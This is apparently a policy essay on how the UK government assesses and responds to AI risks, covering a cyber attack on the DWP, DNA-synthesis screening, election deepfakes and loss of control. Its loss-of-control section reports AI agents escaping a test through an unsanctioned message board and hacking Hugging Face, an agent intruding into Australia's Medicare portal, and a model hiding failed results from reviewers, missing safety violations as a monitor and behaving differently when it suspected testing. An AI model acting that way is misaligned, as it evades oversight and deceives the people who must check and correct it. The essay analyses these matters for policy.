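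NCSC officials do not entirely agree on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects it to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable. The annual review predicts that defenders will keep a "structural advantage", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. The two views are compatible if defenders eventually catch up, but the advantage is worth little to an organisation that cannot afford to replace its old computers.

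### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 26 November 2026 a cyber attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. Officials took its online services down as a precaution. Payments continued, and the department found no evidence that the attackers had taken customers' data, although some of the affected systems held it. Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that Universal Credit accounts were back online by 3 December, with patchy access.

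*Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) compares the government's statements about AI's role in the attack, which varied in confidence. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated an attack using AI tools, but later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street's written statement kept to the more cautious wording. McFadden, by then Work and Pensions Secretary, told MPs that the department believed AI tools had enabled the attack.

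The cautious version is safer to repeat. The attack's speed suggests AI involvement, but hackers have used ordinary automated programs for decades. Records of an agent changing its approach after each failure would be better evidence, as would traces of a known framework. The government has not named a suspect, said which agency made the assessment, or said whether AI helped human hackers or agents carried out the attack themselves. If agents did carry it out, they would still be an aid to attackers as long as they did what the attackers wanted.

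Burnham ordered an urgent investigation (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also asked DWP for an expert-led review of the lessons and the Cabinet Secretary for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The National Security Secretariat's listed duties in 2025 included coordinating the response to nationally significant cyber incidents, so it may well have been involved, but the announcement does not mention it.

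### The government's plans for cyber defence

Ministers admitted in their Government Cyber Action Plan, published in January 2026, that the existing approach to cyber security had failed and that they could not meet a target of protecting all government organisations from known flaws by 2030.

The companion plan for the rest of the economy is late. Martin (2026) reports in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that officials first meant to publish it as a national cyber strategy by the end of 2025. They then renamed it, postponed it in July when Starmer resigned, and missed another date in mid-November. The government now plans to publish it on 9 December 2026. In November a House of Lords committee said that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks.

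Schools, councils and hospitals will not be allowed to pay ransoms, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The ban is meant to make them less attractive targets. It could work against criminals who want money, but it would leave a hospital that cannot restore its records with one fewer option, and it would not deter a hostile state that wants disruption.

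The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament, would bring data centres and managed IT providers under stricter rules and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would not cover government services, although the government wants to set an example. After the DWP attack, ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether it should.

Officials are also using AI for defence. The Cabinet Office said in October that two pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The NCSC has £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of "Cyber Shield", a national network of defensive AI agents. The 2026 budget added £500 million for AI testing, AI-powered defences and the protection of public services. However,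 finding flaws is easier than fixing them without breaking the service, and the same IT departments will have to work through the longer lists of flaws that AI produces.

### Biological threats

AI could help someone with harmful intentions understand a dangerous pathogen, plan experiments or work out why one had failed. Turning that advice into a weapon would still take materials, equipment and "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people usually learn in a laboratory. The 2023 generative AI paper argued that these barriers would persist but had been falling, and that AI could make them fall faster. It judged that dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly still hold back terrorists planning sophisticated attacks.

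The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks. It treats AI as one of several fast-moving technologies that could help defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine design, but could also help attackers by making it easier to use biology to cause harm. Its commitments fall under four headings: understand, prevent, detect and respond. Most of them, including a "biothreats radar" to bring together information on dangers and a national network for spotting diseases early, would be useful whatever caused an outbreak.

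The commitment most directly relevant to AI is the screening of synthetic DNA. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Because screening takes place at the point where a plan on a computer becomes a physical object, it can work even if the AI model that gave the advice had no safeguards.

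In October 2024 DSIT published screening guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA and for their customers. The guidance was voluntary, so a malicious buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Buyers may also split an order between companies or make short sequences on a benchtop machine. AI adds another problem because design tools can propose proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. Mandatory screening would deal with the first problem but not the others.

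### Elections and disinformation

Before the general election of July 2024, ministers and officials worried that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people) would mislead voters. In November 2023 a fake recording had already appeared to show London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, belittling Remembrance weekend. Khan said it had nearly caused serious disorder.

The Defending Democracy Taskforce, under the Security Minister, brought together departments, agencies and police. The Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit coordinated the practical work, and the NCSC offered candidates and officials extra protection for their personal devices and accounts. Much of this dealt with hacking and intimidation, which would have needed attention even without AI.

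Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found only 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the campaign, and no evidence that these had changed the result. The researchers were more concerned about other harms, such as abuse of candidates and voters' growing doubt about whether genuine material was real.

The 2024 general election was also a weak test of deepfakes, because Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats and even a successful deepfake was unlikely to matter nationally. A count of viral cases would miss material in private messaging groups, and the tools have improved a great deal since. The finding is good evidence against the more alarming predictions for 2024, but a poor guide to a close election in 2028 or 2029.

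Government monitoring of disinformation has caused more controversy in Britain than deepfakes have. In 2019 the government set up a Counter Disinformation Unit in what was then the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The unit studied false stories online and, when a post seemed to break a social media company's own rules, could flag it to the company. In January 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published documents, some obtained through personal data requests, showing that government units had recorded criticism of pandemic policy by MPs, academics and journalists. The group argued that officials were treating lawful dissent as a security problem, and that a government request puts pressure on a company even when it is free to refuse.

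Ministers replied that the unit looked for trends in public material and did not monitor individuals. Companies decided for themselves what to remove, and the unit had a blanket ban on referring posts by politicians, political parties or journalists. Later in 2023 the government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team.

The ban addresses only part of the objection, because it applies to referrals and the documents concerned what officials had collected. It also does not protect academics or ordinary members of the public. The new name does not by itself limit what the team may collect, although it suggests a narrower focus on national security. Outsiders cannot check the government's account without seeing which posts the team has flagged.

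## Loss of control over AI: who assesses it and who would respond

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Governments deter, sanction or prosecute attackers, but none of these works on an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. The company running the system may have meant no harm and may not know that something has gone wrong.

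In July 2026 OpenAI agents got round the limits of an internal test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee. According to the *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) from Public Citizen, an American campaign group, the system was active outside its test environment for about four days and carried out thousands of actions on the open internet, and OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for a week. Crisis procedures assume that somebody raises the alarm and that officials then have time to gather facts and call ministers together, but in this case the agents had finished before anyone could have raised the alarm.

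Loss of control can also overlap with misuse. A hostile state might release an agent that goes well beyond its instructions, and responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face. The November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions left a similar doubt.

### Testing, assessing and commanding

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models to measure what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. It has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026). Narayan compared today's task with that of the first factory inspectors, whom Parliament created in 1833 because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. But those inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, whereas AISI relies on companies to let it test their models.

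That access failed in 2026, when Anthropic withheld its latest model from the Institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). By 12 October the Institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's main source of evidence on loss of control therefore depends on the goodwill of a few companies and a foreign government.

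The UK government assesses national risks through the National Security Risk Assessment, whose public version treats AI only as a chronic risk. No published document therefore appears to assign responsibility for a loss-of-control emergency.

A lead department would normally command the response, with ministers meeting in COBR if the incident were serious enough. There does not seem to be a publicly named lead department for this risk. Muncaster reports that Narayan has asked the culture department, which handles cyber policy, to work with the NCSC and AISI on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. That planning role does not put them in charge of a response, and the lack of a clear lead could delay one by hours.

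It is also unclear what ministers could order. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary emergency regulations, which might cover disconnecting a British data centre, but they did not use that power even during the pandemic. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow ministers to direct regulated organisations to take steps such as isolating a high-risk system when national security is at stake. Neither power would extend to a server in Virginia. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by American politicians, would give the homeland security secretary a more direct power to order a company to shut down a model. It was still in committee in early September, according to The Next Web (2026).

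### How the institutions developed

On 18 July 2023, while Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council, James Cleverly, then Foreign Secretary, chaired the Council's first meeting on AI. The speakers included the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Cleverly wanted AI to be "safe and predictable by design", a goal that covers accidents as well as attacks. The meeting produced no resolution, and its main effect was probably to build interest in the Bletchley Park summit that autumn.

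The government's taskforce on foundation models became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, announced an advisory board in September 2023. Alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, the board included three security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security; and Matthew Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser who now runs the Secretariat day to day. Collins's place on the board is one of the clearest public links between the Secretariat and the testing of frontier models, but the role was only advisory. Hogarth answered to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and the taskforce belonged to DSIT.

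DSIT also set up a central AI risk function in 2023, as a white paper on AI regulation had promised. It was meant to identify and monitor risks that crossed the boundaries between regulators. It kept the department's AI risk register, which Jarvis told Parliament included loss of control. On paper, the function came closer than any other body to assessing this risk for the whole country. When Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, the function's work presumably moved to the Cabinet Office with the rest of AI strategy, but the government has said little in public about it.

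The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, covered a broad range of harms, including upheaval in the labour market and the concentration of "unaccountable power into the hands of a few", as well as threats to public safety and international security.

### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the Institute's focus on serious risks, such as weapons development, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of the department would handle. It would also have a new criminal misuse team working with the Home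 Office.

Critics thought the government was narrowing the Institute's purpose. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected to the exclusion of bias. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the American research group AI Now Institute, feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would help companies sell the armed forces systems that were not ready. Khlaaf wanted the evaluators kept well away from partnerships with industry.

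Kyle explicitly excluded bias in his letter, as the critics said, but he did not exclude loss of control. He cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

The Institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. In May 2026 AI Security Institute researchers published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and in June they released a benchmark on how AI systems respond when users probe their identity, which is not a narrow security topic. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. Those figures matter because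 companies increasingly use one AI system to check another.

Khlaaf's concern about superficial scrutiny is harder to dismiss. According to Faisal, the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so even careful testers can give false reassurance.

### The steps of 2026

Burnham's government began its work on AI with a focus on growth rather than safety. It launched the AI Taskforce on 24 July 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives its remit as transforming public services and unlocking prosperity. Patrick Vallance chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister. Its officials report to Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo. Ollie Ilott, a former director of the Institute, became the Taskforce's director general in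 August (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

Security became more prominent in September, when Jade Leung became vice-chair of the Institute, which she had helped to build, and security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her appointment gives the two bodies a useful link, but she was also stepping back, for personal reasons, from full-time jobs as the Prime Minister's AI adviser and the Institute's chief technology officer.

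Narayan has attended Cabinet since July. In October he described his seat there as a sign that the government takes the risks seriously, whereas in July he had talked mainly about the combination of industry, security and public services. The job probably always covered both the risks and these wider areas, but the emphasis had clearly changed after a summer of incidents.

The measures of 12 October were the first to deal with loss of control by name. Officials would look at how to respond to incidents involving AI agents and how companies might report near misses. The Cabinet Office said the government would "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, though press reports made the changes sound more settled.

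Near-miss reporting could be the most useful of these ideas, because there are too few serious incidents to learn from, but the details will be difficult. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the scheme would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined an incident. Baker also pointed out that organisations cannot report incidents they have not noticed. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light. The bill's main duties fall on essential services, data centres and IT providers, so an AI developer whose agent escaped from a test might have nothing to report under it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Narayan told the MPs examining the bill that reporting thresholds would be specific to each sector, according to Parallel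 Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*. Such thresholds suit a failure at a water company better than an agent moving between sectors.

On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the committee's purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, but does not explain how it will divide the work with the National Security Council.

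| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Taskforce | In place |
| AI minister attends Cabinet | In place |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Announced, with the Prime Minister as chair |
| Plan for AI-agent incidents | Work under way, nothing published |
| Near-miss reporting | Under consideration |
| Loss-of-control changes to the cyber bill | Under consideration, and the bill is not yet law |
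| International "Manchester Compact" on AI | A British aim for the G20 summit in November 2027 |

So far, the government has only made appointments and changed how it is organised, and it has promised but not yet taken the steps that would affect an incident.

### The Institute's letter

Burnham's announcement drew on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page letter of 29 November from the Institute's directors. Burnham had it published the next day. Its central judgement was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times reported that the directors believed this but remained "highly uncertain".

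The directors' argument starts from the fact that companies already use AI to build AI. Anthropic reported that its models led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. If AI systems take over more of this work, each generation can help build the next one sooner, while people understand less of how it was built. Researchers call the fully automated version of this process recursive self-improvement. The directors added that nobody knows how to ensure that a model always does what its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on much more capable systems.

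The strength of the evidence for these claims varies. The lack of a dependable method is well established, and the AI Security Institute's own tests support this. The figures on automated research come from the companies, which have reasons to make their models look impressive. The forecast has the weakest support, as the directors acknowledged. The Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, says there were reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

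The best measurement behind the letter is the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Institute had estimated this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months. Even at the older rate, tasks would become eight times as long in two years, and the newest models are improving faster than either rate. This is strong evidence that one dangerous ability is growing quickly, but the directors' judgement also depends on how fast the means of control are improving, which this measurement doesn't show.

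Burnham was less cautious than the directors were in their letter. He read out the words "highly uncertain" to MPs, but he also told them "we're at the tipping point", as ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. The directors' wording is the better guide to what the government's experts think.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through the G20. They called superintelligence a threat to national and international security in their letter, which the campaign group ControlAI published. *70 UK lawmakers want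 a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers among the signatories, along with Robin Butler, the former head of the civil service who led the 2004 review of intelligence on Iraq.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had proposed it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without ministers' support.

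In May, Narayan had told MPs that the government relied on the Institute, a growing industry of independent checkers, and "robust regulation at the point of use". Regulation at that point is poorly suited to loss of control, because the summer's incidents all arose in testing or development, before any customer had used the systems. The signatories were right that rules on use leave a gap, and the Institute's letter later strengthened their case.

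A British ban would still have serious problems. Lawmakers would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a court, and a developer might not know that a model met the definition until after training it. Most leading companies train their models abroad, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The international half of the request is more persuasive, and Burnham has since moved some way towards it. His proposed compact includes the principle that humans must always retain control. Taken literally, that would rule out any system people could not control, but companies could keep building more capable systems until somebody decided that they had reached the limit.

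### Should the security machinery lead?

One option is to put the National Security Adviser, the Secretariat and the intelligence agencies in charge. They have access to secret intelligence, which could reveal an accident that a foreign government or company was hiding. They are used to working at night and at weekends with incomplete information. They also work close to the Prime Minister, which helps when departments disagree.

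The argument from crisis command is the strongest of these. COBR already exists and departments know how to use it, so the government would not have to invent something new during an emergency. Intelligence is a reason to involve the agencies, but they can share what they know without leading. The argument from authority is weaker than it looks, because the Secretariat can press departments but apparently cannot give them orders. The authority that matters is the Prime Minister's, and the new AI Cabinet Committee will have that too.

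On the other hand, loss of control is a technical problem, and the Secretariat is mainly a coordinating staff. The expertise is at the Institute, whose annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to ABC News. Secrecy would also do damage, because hospitals, data centres and rival AI companies can learn from a near miss only if somebody tells them about it. Burnham published the Institute's letter within a day, so outsiders could compare his claims with those of his experts, which they cannot do with a paper for the National Security Council.

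Parliament would also find it harder to ask questions. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy struggled to get the National Security Adviser to appear, and then heard him in private. By contrast, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote publicly to Narayan in September to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, and said she would publish the reply.

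The Institute is outside the security machinery, but that does not make it independent. It now belongs to the same office as a Taskforce whose main purpose is to spread the use of AI, and one minister is responsible for both. An earlier government plan would have turned it into an arm's-length body and made the companies' commitments binding, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. ControlAI wants an independent regulator. Companies might share less with a body that could punish them, but the trouble over access in 2026 suggests their goodwill is not very dependable either.

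On balance, the security machinery should command the response to a serious incident but should not lead on the risk as a whole. The Institute is better placed to test models and publish what it finds. The most urgent need is for a named owner to decide how much danger the country is in and make departments prepare for it. The Cabinet Office could appoint one without a new law.
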